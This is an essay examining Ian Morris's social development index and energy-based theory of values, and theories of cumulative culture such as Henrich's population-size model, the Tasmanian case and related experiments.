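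For each trait, the region with the highest value in 2000 CE gets 250 points. Every other score is in proportion:

points = 250 × (value at the date ÷ highest value in 2000)

Morris estimates that the Western core around 1 CE, for example, captured 31,000 kilocalories of energy per person per day, compared with 230,000 in the United States in 2000. The formula gives 250 × 31,000 ÷ 230,000 = 33.70 points. His table has 33.78. Most of his other energy scores before 2000 are too high by the same quarter of a percent, which makes no difference to the results. The city of Rome had about a million people, roughly one twenty-seventh of the population of Tokyo in 2000, so the Western core earns 9.36 points for organisation. War-making adds 0.12 and information technology 0.04. The total is 33.78 + 9.36 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 43.30 points out of a possible 1,000.

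| Western core | Energy | Organisation | War-making | Information | Total | Energy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | 4.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.36 | 100% |
| 1000 BCE | 21.79 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 22.30 | 98% |
| 1 CE | 33.78 | 9.36 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 43.30 | 78% |
| 1000 CE | 28.33 | 1.87 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 30.28 | 94% |
| 1800 CE | 41.41 | 8.43 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 50.63 | 82% |
| 1900 CE | 100.25 | 61.80 | 5.00 | 3.19 | 170.24 | 59% |
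| 2000 CE | 250.00 | 156.37 | 250.00 | 250.00 | 906.37 | 28% |

Morris borrowed the equal weights from the anthropologist Raoul Naroll, who built a similar index in 1956 and saw no obvious reason to favour any one trait. But weights that are equal in 2000 are very unequal in earlier periods, because the more a trait has grown since then, the less it contributes to the earlier scores. By these scores the United States had about 2,000 times Rome's capacity for war, so military capacity adds almost nothing to Rome's total. In a review of *The Measure of Civilization*, the 2013 book version of the index, for the website EH.Net, the economic historian Eric Jones also noted that energy capture contributes most to the combined score.

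Before 1800, then, the index mostly measures energy capture, with city size added. It therefore cannot be used to test White's law, which requires a measure of development that is independent of energy capture.

### Where the energy figures come from

Morris started from a diagram that Earl Cook published in *Scientific American* in 1971. Cook gave daily energy use per person at six stages: 2,000 kilocalories for the earliest humans, 5,000 for hunters, 12,000 for the farmers of south-west Asia around 5000 BCE, 26,000 for north-western Europe around 1400 CE, 77,000 for western Europe around 1860 and 230,000 for the richest countries about 1970. Morris took these figures as a guide to what was normal for each way of life. He then used more detailed evidence to estimate how far the Eastern and Western cores differed from them.

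In 2022 Morris complained that Cook had given no sources but said his own results kept coming out close to Cook's. The agreement is less impressive because Morris started with Cook's numbers. He did cut Cook's figure for 5000 BCE from 12,000 to 8,000. Houses and household goods show that energy capture grew faster after that date, and if it had started from 12,000, it would have reached about 30,000 by the late Bronze Age. People in 1200 BCE would then have lived nearly as well as people under the Roman emperors, but remains from 1200 BCE do not suggest this.

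Morris had three kinds of evidence for Rome itself, one of which was wages. Scheidel had worked out how much wheat Roman workers could buy with a day's pay. Converted to energy, the results range from 15,500 to 43,000 kilocalories in the city of Rome and from 12,000 to 30,000 in Pompeii, with an average of about 25,000. But wage records survive for only a few occupations, and most people probably worked on family farms or in family businesses.

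Another was economists' estimates of output per head, which are far lower, at around 10,700 kilocalories per working day for the empire as a whole. The economists started with the food people needed and added at most 75 percent for everything else. Morris thinks this badly underestimates fuel. Farming peoples in cold climates have often burned 2.5 tonnes of wood, straw and similar material per person per year, or 12,000 to 22,000 kilocalories a day.

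The rest of the evidence is archaeological. Roman houses were larger than Greek ones, and good drains and roofs spread well down the social scale. Monte Testaccio, a rubbish heap in Rome, contains the remains of 25 million olive oil jars. Shipwrecks in the Mediterranean and lead pollution in bogs and ice both peaked between about 100 BCE and 200 CE. Morris concluded that he should add about 400 percent to the food figure to account for non-food energy, which gives a total of 31,000 kilocalories, about 25,000 of them non-food.

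In *Why America Is Not a New Rome* (2010), Smil put modern American energy use at thirty to fifty times the Roman level, which implies only 4,600 to 7,700 kilocalories for Rome. Morris objects that this would place Rome among the simplest farming societies on record, and that it conflicts with Smil's earlier figures for wood use in the eighteenth century. Morris seems right that Smil's estimate is too low. But jars, wrecks and traces of lead are much better evidence of the rise and fall in energy use than of its level in kilocalories. If Smil's upper figure were correct, Rome's total would drop from 43 points to about 18.

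The estimates for foragers are in some ways more reliable, because the range of plausible values is narrower. People in 14,000 BCE needed at least 2,000 kilocalories of food a day, and their fires, clothes and huts took about as much again. If they had used much more, archaeologists would have found richer remains. The estimates for the period between these foragers and classical Greece depend on comparing archaeological remains. At Abu Hureyra in Syria, for example, the post-holes of flimsy huts from 12,000 BCE lie beneath a sturdy mud-brick house from about 8000 BCE. Morris guesses that energy capture rose from 4,000 to 5,000 kilocalories between 14,000 and 10,800 BCE and admits that he has "no firm basis" for the figure. Researchers have done much less work on the East, and he found few quantitative estimates for it.

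Some scholars reject the whole exercise. Morris reports that the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, in *The Dawn of Everything*, called attempts to measure ancient incomes "a bit silly" and singled out his own. He replies that historians who describe the past in words make the same judgements, and that using numbers at least makes them explicit. That is true, but printing a score to two decimal places also makes it look much more precise than the guess behind it.

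### Leads, ceilings and the break after 1800

On the index, the West pulled ahead soon after 14,000 BCE. Farming began there about two thousand years earlier than in China, and the East narrowed the gap only slowly. The East took the lead in the sixth century CE, after the western half of the Roman Empire had broken up, and kept it until the late eighteenth century. Morris dates these two changes to 541 and 1773, which is more precise than his data allow. The West has led for roughly 90 percent of the time since the ice age.

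Morris thinks this pattern contradicts both explanations of the West's advantage. The East led for twelve centuries, which should not have happened if the advantage had been locked in since prehistory. The West also led for most of the previous fourteen thousand years, which should not have happened if its advantage were a recent accident. A critic could answer that an early lead in farming need not have anything to do with steam engines, since the index records who was ahead at each date but cannot show that one lead caused another.

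Both regions also seem to have reached the same ceiling. Energy capture peaked at 31,000 kilocalories in the Roman core around 100 CE and at 30,500 in Song China around 1200, before falling in both. Morris connects this with the historian E. A. Wrigley's distinction between organic economies and those that run on fossil fuels. In an organic economy, nearly everything comes from plants, so the same land has to supply food, fodder, firewood and timber, and producing more of one means producing less of another.

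His breakdown for Britain in 1800 fits this idea well. Of the 38,000 kilocalories captured per person, about 7,000 came from fossil fuel. The remaining 31,000 is exactly the Roman figure. By 1900, however, food, wood and other plant and animal materials alone came to 51,000 kilocalories in the Western core. This suggests that the ceiling was partly a limit on what people could harvest and move with muscle, wind and water. Once they had railways and steamships, they could also draw on distant fields and forests.

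The West's social development score grew by an average of about 0.016 percent a year between 14,000 BCE and 1800 CE, and by about 1.4 percent a year over the next two centuries. Morris regards this jump as an extreme case of an acceleration that had been under way for thousands of years, not a complete break with the past. Its size depends heavily on which traits the index includes. The whole index rose eighteenfold between 1800 and 2000, while energy capture rose only sixfold, and war-making and information technology supplied 58 percent of the points the West gained. Morris has also extended the Western and Eastern scores forward to 2103, when he expects the East to have caught up.

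### What happens when the scores or weights change

Morris accepts that every score may be wrong and asks how large the errors would have to be to change the overall pattern. He first assumes that all his scores are off by 10 percent, too low for one region and too high for the other. If he overrated the West, it still led for 56 percent of the time, and if he overrated the East, it still led for seven centuries. With errors of 20 percent the pattern disappears, and either the West was always ahead or the East led for 90 percent of the time. He concedes that even 15 percent might be enough to undermine his argument.

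Morris rules out larger errors in his scores because they would produce absurd results. For instance, raising Western scores by 20 percent and lowering Eastern ones by as much would put the Roman core only five points behind industrial Japan in 1900. This is a sensible check, but it relies on what historians already believe about Rome and Japan, so the index cannot count as independent evidence for those beliefs.

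He also tried halving the growth of Western energy capture in the first millennium BCE, which reduces the Roman figure to 25,500 kilocalories. This hardly changes the long-run curve, but it puts the East ahead on energy, because his figure for the Han core at that date is 27,000. The West would then have kept its overall lead only because Rome was a larger city than any in China.

The simplest way to reweight the index is to keep only energy. Morris did this and found much the same history, with the East leading from about 550 to 1750 and a ceiling just above 30,000 kilocalories. This is unsurprising, since energy supplies most of the early points. He kept the other traits in the main index because energy alone doesn't reflect how differently people now use it. By his account, energy capture per person roughly doubled during the twentieth century, while war-making capacity grew fiftyfold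 and information technology eightyfold.

Other choices matter more. Leaving out war-making cuts the West's lead in 2000 from 60 percent to 19 percent, because Morris gives the United States twenty times the military capacity of the East. The year used to set the scale also matters. The next table uses his estimates and equal weights throughout, but its right-hand columns assign 250 points to the highest value in 1800 instead of 2000.

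| Date | West, yardstick 2000 | East, yardstick 2000 | West, yardstick 1800 | East, yardstick 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | 43 | 34 | 526 | 348 |
| 1600 | 36 | 41 | 432 | 483 |
| 1700 | 41 | 42 | 643 | 518 |
| 1800 | 51 | 50 | 955 | 659 |

With the earlier yardstick, the West overtakes the East in the seventeenth century, at least a hundred years before Morris's date and well before steam power transformed industry, because guns and printed books now count for as much as energy. Preferring this version would be rash, since it multiplies tiny and uncertain scores by several hundred. (Morris's table also exaggerates the Eastern lead in 1700, because it gives the East a total of 45.29 when the four scores add up to 42.29.) Still, the date when the West took the lead is central to the dispute he wanted to settle, and it depends on a choice he made for convenience.

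The sociologist Christopher Chase-Dunn, who studies the rise and fall of systems of states at the University of California, Riverside, welcomed the index in a 2013 review. He praised Morris for defining his concepts and stating his assumptions, which he thought unusual in a historian, and for improving on earlier lists of city sizes. But he thought Morris focused too much on the cores and wrote too little about states on the edges that conquered older centres and built large empires, as Macedonia did under Alexander. An index of cores can show that the leading region moved, but it includes these states only after their conquests. Chase-Dunn also wanted more on capitalism, and on whether the way societies develop had itself changed over time.

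### Energy and values

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), Morris extends the argument from what societies can do to what their members think is right. Pitetti (2017) explains in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* that Morris treats values as traits that people adjust to improve their group's chances of survival. Each way of capturing energy creates its own problems, and groups whose values help solve them do better than their rivals. Societies that capture energy in the same way therefore end up with similar values, which Morris summarizes as "each age gets the thought it needs".

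On this theory, foragers favour equality and are fairly tolerant of violence. Farming needs a large workforce with a complex division of labour, so farmers come to accept kings, nobles and wide differences in wealth, and they grow less tolerant of people who settle quarrels by force. People in fossil-fuel societies want equality again and tolerate violence least. Ranalli (2016) points out in *Fueling Value Change* that tolerance of violence falls at each stage, while tolerance of political, economic and gender hierarchy rises with farming and then declines, by different amounts for each kind.

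Farmers could believe in equality, but Morris thinks communities that did would tend to lose out. His example, which Pitetti retells, is a research trip to Kenya. Morris and his companion arrived determined not to behave like colonial anthropologists with underpaid servants, but soon found they could not look after themselves and hired local women to cook and fetch water. Morris took this as a case of people adopting a farming society's values once they had to live in one.

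Pitetti draws a different lesson, arguing that Kenya supplies resources and labour to the same world economy as England, so the two countries do not belong to different ages. Morris had benefited from cheap foreign labour in England too, and in Kenya he saw it up close. This is a good objection to the anecdote, but the theory does not depend on the anecdote. Testing the theory would require comparing many communities that changed their source of energy at different times, to see whether their values changed afterwards.

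The book includes four critical responses and a reply by Morris. The historian of China Jonathan Spence found "a certain blandness" in its picture of the world and no feeling of what it was like to live in these societies. Richard Seaford, a scholar of ancient Greece, argued that classical Athens, where male citizens governed themselves as political equals in a farming economy, is too important an exception to treat as a minor qualification. Morris readily accepted the charge of reductionism in answering both. He said that all scholarship simplifies, and that the question is how much simplification a problem requires. His three types are deliberate abstractions, which he claims describe perhaps 95 percent of everyone who has ever lived.

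This answers Spence better than Seaford. A theory of averages need not convey daily life, but it should explain why some farmers came to share power when most did not. Morris could point out that Athens had many slaves and shut women out of politics, so it was less of an exception than its citizens' equality suggests. But the amount of energy captured does not explain why Athens differed. Morris estimates that Greeks in the fourth century BCE captured between 20,000 and 25,000 kilocalories a day, more than the farmers of the early Bronze Age and less than the Romans, and kings or emperors ruled both groups.

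Pitetti makes a similar complaint about the third type and recommends Timothy Mitchell's *Carbon Democracy* (2011) as a better model. Mitchell studies where companies built mines, wells and pipelines and how this affected the power of owners and workers. Coal was handled by many miners and railwaymen, who could halt the supply by striking, whereas oil needed fewer workers and often flowed through pipelines. If Mitchell is right, the politics of a fossil-fuel society depend partly on which fuel it burns, and grouping both fuels into one stage hides that difference.

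An older difficulty for this theory comes from Sungir, a site east of Moscow where foragers buried their dead about 32,000 years ago. One grave held a man with some 3,000 beads of mammoth ivory, and another held two children with about 10,000 beads between them and long spears made from straightened tusks. At half an hour each, the beads would have taken about 6,500 hours to make. The children were too young to have earned such treatment as hunters or leaders, so they may have inherited their rank. According to the theory, foragers should not have inherited rank.

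Morris treats Sungir as an anomaly, and he never claimed that all foragers were egalitarian. A lavish funeral might reflect grief or ritual rather than rank. But so few burials survive from that period that nobody can say how unusual Sungir was. Later foragers with dense food supplies, such as the salmon-fishing peoples of America's north-west coast, certainly had nobles and slaves. This suggests that hierarchy depends less on farming itself than on a rich supply of food that people can store and others can seize.

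Seaford's other objection is political. He argues that Morris assumes competition and efficiency drive all cultural change, and so makes the outlook of modern capitalism seem like a law of nature. Morris replies that the manipulative ruling class behind such ideologies is "a figment of modern academics' imaginations", and that people mostly rely on common sense, which he defines as the ability to learn from experience. According to Pitetti, Morris later equates common sense with embracing markets and wage labour, which gives Seaford's objection some support. Morris's reply also overlooks the possibility that landlords teach peasants to accept hierarchy because it benefits the landlords, even if the village would survive just as well without it. Seaford's charge, if true, would show that the theory favours modern capitalism, but not that the theory is mistaken.

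According to the account of her essay in *The Humanist*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard criticises Morris for inferring from his research into what people have valued that real values do not exist. She also argues that moral progress is real. Explaining why farmers accepted slavery does not settle whether slavery was wrong, just as explaining why people once thought the Sun went round the Earth does not settle which one moves. Even if Morris's history is entirely correct, he would also need a philosophical argument to show that there are no real values.

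*When the Lights Go Out*, an essay by the novelist Margaret Atwood, is about human values after the collapse of civilisation. Morris's theory predicts that if people lost their fuel and machines and had to live by farming again, belief in equality would weaken over the following generations, however firmly the survivors held it at first. If that belief lasted among farmers who remembered the industrial world, that would be evidence that values depend on what people learn from their predecessors as well as on how they get their energy.

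## Cumulative culture: how knowledge builds up across generations

According to the knowledge theory, societies change mainly because people learn from their predecessors and add to what they learn. Boyd and Richerson have developed this theory since the 1980s, and the psychologist Michael Tomasello and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich have extended it. All four hold that people outdo other animals mainly because they learn skills from earlier generations that no individual could have invented. Even a clever castaway in the Arctic would freeze or starve long before working out how to sew a parka, build a kayak and make a harpoon. The Inuit could do these things because many generations had copied what worked and occasionally improved it.

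Boyd and Richerson call their version dual-inheritance theory, because people inherit culture as well as genes. The philosopher Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, explains that natural selection gave all humans the same basic habits of learning from others, and that those habits allowed very different cultures to develop. The theory does not require ideas to replicate as genes do. For example, someone who learns to bake from two aunts may blend their recipes.

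### The ratchet

Tomasello compares the process to a ratchet, a toothed wheel with a catch that stops it from slipping back. Inventions turn the wheel, and accurate copying is the catch. Many animals invent useful tricks, but a trick that no other animal copies accurately is lost when its inventor dies.

Accuracy matters more for skills with more steps. Learners who have a 1 percent chance of getting each step wrong will copy a ten-step skill perfectly 90 percent of the time, but a hundred-step skill only 37 percent of the time. Tomasello distinguishes imitation, in which a learner reproduces the teacher's actions, from emulation, in which the learner sees what result is possible and works out how to achieve it. He thinks apes mostly emulate. Emulation may be enough for cracking nuts, but someone who saw only a finished bow would not learn how to season the wood.

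People also choose whom to copy, favouring the skilled, the successful and the prestigious, and they often follow the majority. This saves much trial and error, but they may also copy things that don't contribute to success, such as a skilled hunter's lucky charm as well as his arrows.

In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), the biologist Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the last and giving a better reward. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached the final stage within two and a half hours. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it in 30 hours, and no capuchin did in 53. The children taught and imitated one another and shared their rewards, which the other animals hardly did. The box may have favoured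 the children because humans designed it, but the result is what Tomasello's theory predicts.

### Whether accumulation is unique to humans

In *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (2018), Alex Mesoudi and Alex Thornton set out four core criteria for cumulative culture. First, an individual changes a behaviour, usually by trial and error. Second, others learn the new version from that individual. Third, the new version works better than the old one. Fourth, these steps repeat, so that performance keeps improving. Mesoudi and Thornton treat other features of human culture, such as combining ideas from separate traditions, as extensions that are not required.

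Some animals appear to meet the core criteria for cumulative culture. In *Cumulative culture can emerge from collective intelligence in animal groups*, Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro (2017) had homing pigeons fly in pairs and repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a novice. Over successive pairings the routes home became more direct, eventually more so than those of birds that flew alone or with a fixed partner.

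A stricter definition requires the behaviour to exceed what one individual could invent, but this doesn't clearly exclude animals either. Alice Bridges and colleagues reported in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024) that no bee solved a two-step puzzle box unaided, while a third of those paired with a trained bee learned to do it. However, the experimenters had to train the demonstrators with extra rewards, so the bees passed on a solution that none of them had invented.

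Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024) that faithful transmission and cumulative change are both too common in nature to explain human success. A young leafcutter ant queen, for example, takes a mouthful of fungus from her mother's nest to start her own colony, and over millions of years the ants' fungus has become genetically different from its wild relatives. They think human culture is distinctive because it has no evident limit. Pigeons can improve a route only until it is a straight line, whereas people can go on from bows to guns to rockets. They suggest that this is because people can hold long sequences of actions in mind, with smaller goals nested inside larger ones.

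The two sides disagree less than the title suggests, since an open-ended culture still has to keep its earlier advances to add to them. But if Morgan and Feldman are right, better copying alone could not have turned an ape's culture into a human one, because the apes would soon have run out of improvements to copy. Their claim does not explain why some human societies accumulated so much more knowledge than others, because people in all of them have the same mental abilities.

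### How the number of learners affects a skill

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modeled how population size affects skill. Suppose a society has N net-makers, each with a skill score z. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best of them. Most fall short, but a few do better through luck or experiment. Henrich describes their results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. The most common result is α (alpha) below the teacher's score, and β (beta) measures how widely the results vary.

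The calculation depends on how good the best net-maker is likely to be. If a is the peak of the existing generation's curve, the chance that one person's score is below x is

exp(−e^(−(x − a)/β))

The best score is below x only if all N scores are. The chance of that is the expression above raised to the power N, which equals

exp(−e^(−(x − a − β ln N)/β))

This is the same curve shifted upwards by β ln N. The average of a Gumbel distribution is 0.577β above its peak (0.577 is Euler's constant), so on average:

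- the old generation scores a + 0.577β
- its best member scores a + 0.577β + β ln N
- the new generation scores the best member's score − α + 0.577β

Subtracting the old generation's average from the new one gives the change in average skill:

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The loss in copying, α, lowers skill. The other term raises it, because a larger group is likely to contain a more skilled person to copy. Variation among learners helps because nobody would surpass the teacher if everyone made the same mistake.

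Skill improves when Δz̄ is positive, which requires N to exceed a critical number:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

The table gives this number for two skills, one slightly harder to copy than the other. It also gives the change per generation for three different numbers of learners.

| α/β | Critical number of learners | Change with 4,000 | Change with 1,000 | Change with 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 616 | +1.87β | +0.48β | +0.26β |
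| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87β | −0.52β | −0.74β |

When the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, the easier skill keeps improving, though more slowly, while the harder one starts to deteriorate. Because the model depends on the logarithm of N, population growth brings steeply diminishing returns, and raising α/β by one always multiplies the critical number by about 2.7.

### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had so few tools. People reached Tasmania on foot about 34,000 years ago, when it was joined to Australia. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas cut it off, and its inhabitants had no further contact with the mainland until Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century. By then the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers,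 sewn bark canoes and fishing nets.

Some of the difference seems to come from losses. At Rocky Cape, on the north coast, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in deposits from 7,000 years ago. Three thousand years later the ratio was one to fifteen, and by about 3,500 years ago bone tools had disappeared. Fish bones vanished from the island's sites at around the same time. The islanders refused fish with disgust when Europeans offered it. They also had no fitted winter clothing, and wore wallaby skins over their shoulders and grease on their bodies. Their stone tools, however, improved somewhat over the same period.

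Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He counts only adults of one sex, because men and women did different work, which leaves about 1,000 people who practised any particular skill, or 800 without the elderly. According to the table, a population of that size would keep improving the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one. This matches the Tasmanian record, in which stone tools improved and bone tools disappeared. But Henrich did not measure α or β for any Tasmanian tool, so the match shows only that the mechanism could have produced this pattern. The model assumes the same mental abilities in every population, so the explanation does not imply that the islanders were less intelligent than anyone else.

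Other archaeologists have proposed that the islanders dropped these practices because they were no longer worth the effort. Grease may have kept people warmer than wet skins, and seals provided more energy than fish. In reply, Henrich points to Tierra del Fuego, an equally cold place at the tip of South America where foragers also lived on seals, birds and shellfish. The Fuegians had bows, fishing nets, barbed spears and moccasins, and they made their bone-tipped arrows in fourteen steps with seven tools. Their population was at least twice that of the Tasmanians, and they stayed in contact with peoples further north. Climate is therefore a poor explanation for the whole pattern, though there could still be a local reason for any one change.

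Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, accept only one of the supposed losses, that the Tasmanians stopped making bone points. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. After giving them up, the islanders still wove baskets, built bark canoes, mined ochre, made shell necklaces and passed on long songs and dances, all of which were probably harder to learn. It is uncertain whether they had ever fished, since one archaeologist has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. The two sides also disagree about the canoes, which Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy and Henrich describes as crude rafts that women sometimes swam alongside and pulled.

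If making bone points was easier than the skills that survived, Henrich's model wrongly predicts which skills were lost. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and seven colleagues, answers the wider critique but leaves the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper. In an appendix, they argue that archaeologists should judge the bone tools together with what people used them for. Some were probably awls for sewing warm clothes, and making a fitted cloak is far harder than sharpening a bone. This is plausible, but the clothes have not survived. Tasmania is therefore weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because it fits the model only if archaeologists infer a lost craft of tailoring, and the points alone count against it.

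### How far the result depends on the assumptions

Vaesen and colleagues also object that in no society do all young people learn from the single best practitioner. In many small societies, children learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where people copied only their parents or followed the majority, population size had no reliable effect on skill.

Henrich had called his assumption a cautious one, because if skills decay even when everybody finds the best teacher, they should decay faster when people choose badly. He had also considered parents. If learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, his equation becomes

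Δz̄ = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Change is slower, but the critical number stays the same. However, the equation gives no change when p is zero, so it must assume that children copy their parents without loss. If copying a parent is as error-prone as copying anyone else, the same derivation gives a change of −α + β(0.577 + p ln N) for a generation that starts with Gumbel-distributed skills. With α/β at 7 and half the learning from parents, the critical number then rises from 616 to about 380,000.

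Henrich and colleagues have a better answer, based on evidence about how people learn. They argue that children first learn from their parents, then switch if they meet someone clearly better. Among the Aka foragers of central Africa, most people name a parent as their teacher, but young men learn to hunt elephants from great elephant hunters. In Siberia, Khanty sons take over their fathers' ski designs, then adjust them using their own or others' ideas. In a larger population, a learner is more likely to meet someone worth switching to. This evidence shows that people in small societies often learn from experts, but not that they find the best one, so the effect of population is probably weaker than in the original equation.

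The size of the loss also depends on the shape of the distribution. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, replaced Henrich's lopsided curve with a normal one and found that large falls in population still reduced skill, but by less. When the number of learners drops from 4,000 to 1,000, the expected best score falls about a third as much on a normal curve as on a lopsided one with the same spread. Henrich and colleagues describe later data from the anthropologist Adrian Bell, who studied women in Tonga learning a difficult weaving technique and found that their skills fitted the lopsided curve. His estimates of α and β made losses plausible when the instructors weren't skilled enough. Tongans had lost the technique after European contact, and weavers began to reconstruct it from a tattered piece in a museum.

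Another difficulty is how to define "complex". In Henrich's model, a complex skill is one that people copy badly. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, instead counted a technology as complex when its parts depend heavily on one another, so that changing one disrupts the others. They simulated populations of 10 and 500 people over a hundred generations. The larger population did better with simple technologies but lost its consistent advantage as they became more complex. It still produced the best individual designs, but learners could no longer reliably identify them, and copying errors destroyed them before others could build on them.

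Henrich's model also depends on people abandoning a skill once they perform it less well. Vaesen and colleagues describe a village whose nets used to bring in 100 fish a day and now bring in 90. The villagers might practise more, trade for food or accept the smaller catch. Henrich and colleagues reply that many tools don't get worse gradually. If people forget how to make bowstrings, their bows become useless, and so does everything they know about arrows. Both kinds of technology exist, so the model should work better for tools like bows than for tools like nets.

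### Toolkits around the world

The model predicts that larger populations will have more tools, and more complicated ones, if their members learn from each other. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this by comparing the fishing gear that ten island groups used at about the time of European contact. They chose islands because the sea limits contact between groups, and ethnographers had recorded how much contact each group had with others. They counted the types of gear and the number of parts in each. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a crab trap with a baited lever has sixteen.

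Malekula had 1,100 people and 13 types of tool. Hawaii had 275,000 people, about 250 times as many, and 71 types of tool, about five and a half times as many. Hawaii's tools also had twice as many parts on average. The relationship between population and number of tool types is loose, since the Trobriand Islands had 8,000 people and 19 types, while Yap had fewer than 5,000 people and 43. The comparison also covers only ten cases, and the cause could run the other way, because better fishing gear feeds more people.

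*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), by Mark Collard and colleagues, found a similar pattern in a larger sample of 40 small farming and herding societies. Population size accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent of the variation in the total number of parts. The risk of food shortages explained no additional variation.

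Among hunter-gatherers the results are different. *Tool use as adaptation* describes the same team's study of North American groups, in which toolkits were richer where the environment was riskier. People who may starve if a hunt fails have good reason to make specialised gear. Dwight Read (2012) argues in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* that the complexity of foragers' tools depends on risk combined with how often they move camp, and that neither Tasmania nor Oceania supports Henrich's model. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival factor, and only two of them favoured population size.

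Henrich and colleagues object that this tally counts the same or very similar data sets three times and omits eight other studies, including work on cities and languages. They also think most of the negative studies used the wrong population figure, because the census population of a band or tribe may be far smaller than the population that shares its knowledge. Kim Hill and colleagues estimated in *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates* (2014) that a man among the Ache of Paraguay or the Hadza of Tanzania might watch more than 300 other men making tools during his life, whereas a male chimpanzee interacts with only about 20 other males.

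This is a sound objection to the studies of foragers, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because researchers can always blame a failed prediction on unmeasured contact. Neither study that favoured population controlled for specialisation. Larger farming societies tend to have full-time specialists, such as smiths and carpenters, who can master harder skills because they practise them all day. This would still be a benefit of a larger population, but a different one from having more teachers to choose from.

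### Experiments with groups of different sizes

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can set the group size. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Everyone first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net. The net earned more but was easier to get wrong. In each round, players could see the others' scores and study one person's design. The larger groups improved their designs more often and were more likely to keep both skills. The smaller groups often lost the ability to make the net and fell back on the arrowhead, much as Henrich thinks the Tasmanians fell back on simpler tools.

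*Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014), by Muthukrishna and colleagues, reports two experiments with chains of ten laboratory generations. In one, participants reproduced a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software and wrote instructions for the next generation. Performance improved over the generations when participants could learn from five predecessors, but not when they could learn from only one. In the last generation, the worst performer with five teachers did better than the best with one. In the other experiment, the first generation was trained to tie difficult knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster when learners had only one teacher.

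An experiment with paper planes had the opposite result. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, recruited 543 students. Some built eight planes in a row on their own. The others were divided into eight generations, and each built one plane after looking at one, two or four planes from the previous generation, with the same viewing time for each plane.

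| Condition | Change in average flight distance, first to eighth round or generation |
|---|---|
| Working alone | +1.38 m |
| One plane to copy | +1.21 m |
| Two planes to copy | +0.22 m |
| Four planes to copy | −0.23 m |

The larger groups had more varied planes to learn from, and their best early planes flew further, but they made no measurable progress. Participants in every condition tended to copy the planes that flew well, but those who saw several planes copied them less accurately. Fay and colleagues think that the folds and flight distances of four planes were too much to remember.

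They also explain why the earlier experiments came out differently. Participants in those experiments could see who had done best and ignore everyone else, whereas the students with paper planes had to look at everyone. A larger group therefore helps only if learners can find its best members, and Henrich's model assumes they can. Students working alone improved as much as any chain, which is a weakness of the paper plane experiment. Paper planes may be easy enough to work out by trial and error, and Henrich expects group size to matter only for skills that aren't. The students working alone also had eight attempts each, so their results are not directly comparable with those of the chains. Together, these experiments support the mechanism under favourable conditions, but a laboratory generation lasts minutes, and none of them shows how strong the effect was in prehistory.

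### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich generalised the argument in *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016). They regard a society as a network of minds, and argue that its capacity to innovate depends more on how those minds are linked than on how clever each one is. They attribute most inventions to accidents, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas. Four properties of the network affect how many inventions a society makes and keeps.

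One factor is population size. More people have more ideas and make more accidental discoveries, and a skill that many people know is less likely to die out. The number of possible combinations of ideas also rises faster than the population. If each person has one idea, ten people have 45 possible pairs of ideas and twenty people have 190, although most pairs will be useless.

Connection also matters, because people can only combine ideas they have heard of. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many older members of the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks, fish spears or bows and arrows. They lived without these things for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them again. Yet the Polar Inuit are also hard to reconcile with Henrich's equation, because they numbered only a few hundred, far below either critical number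 in the table, and still maintained sledges, harpoons and tailored furs. Houkes notes that critics had already raised cases of small populations maintaining highly complex technologies.

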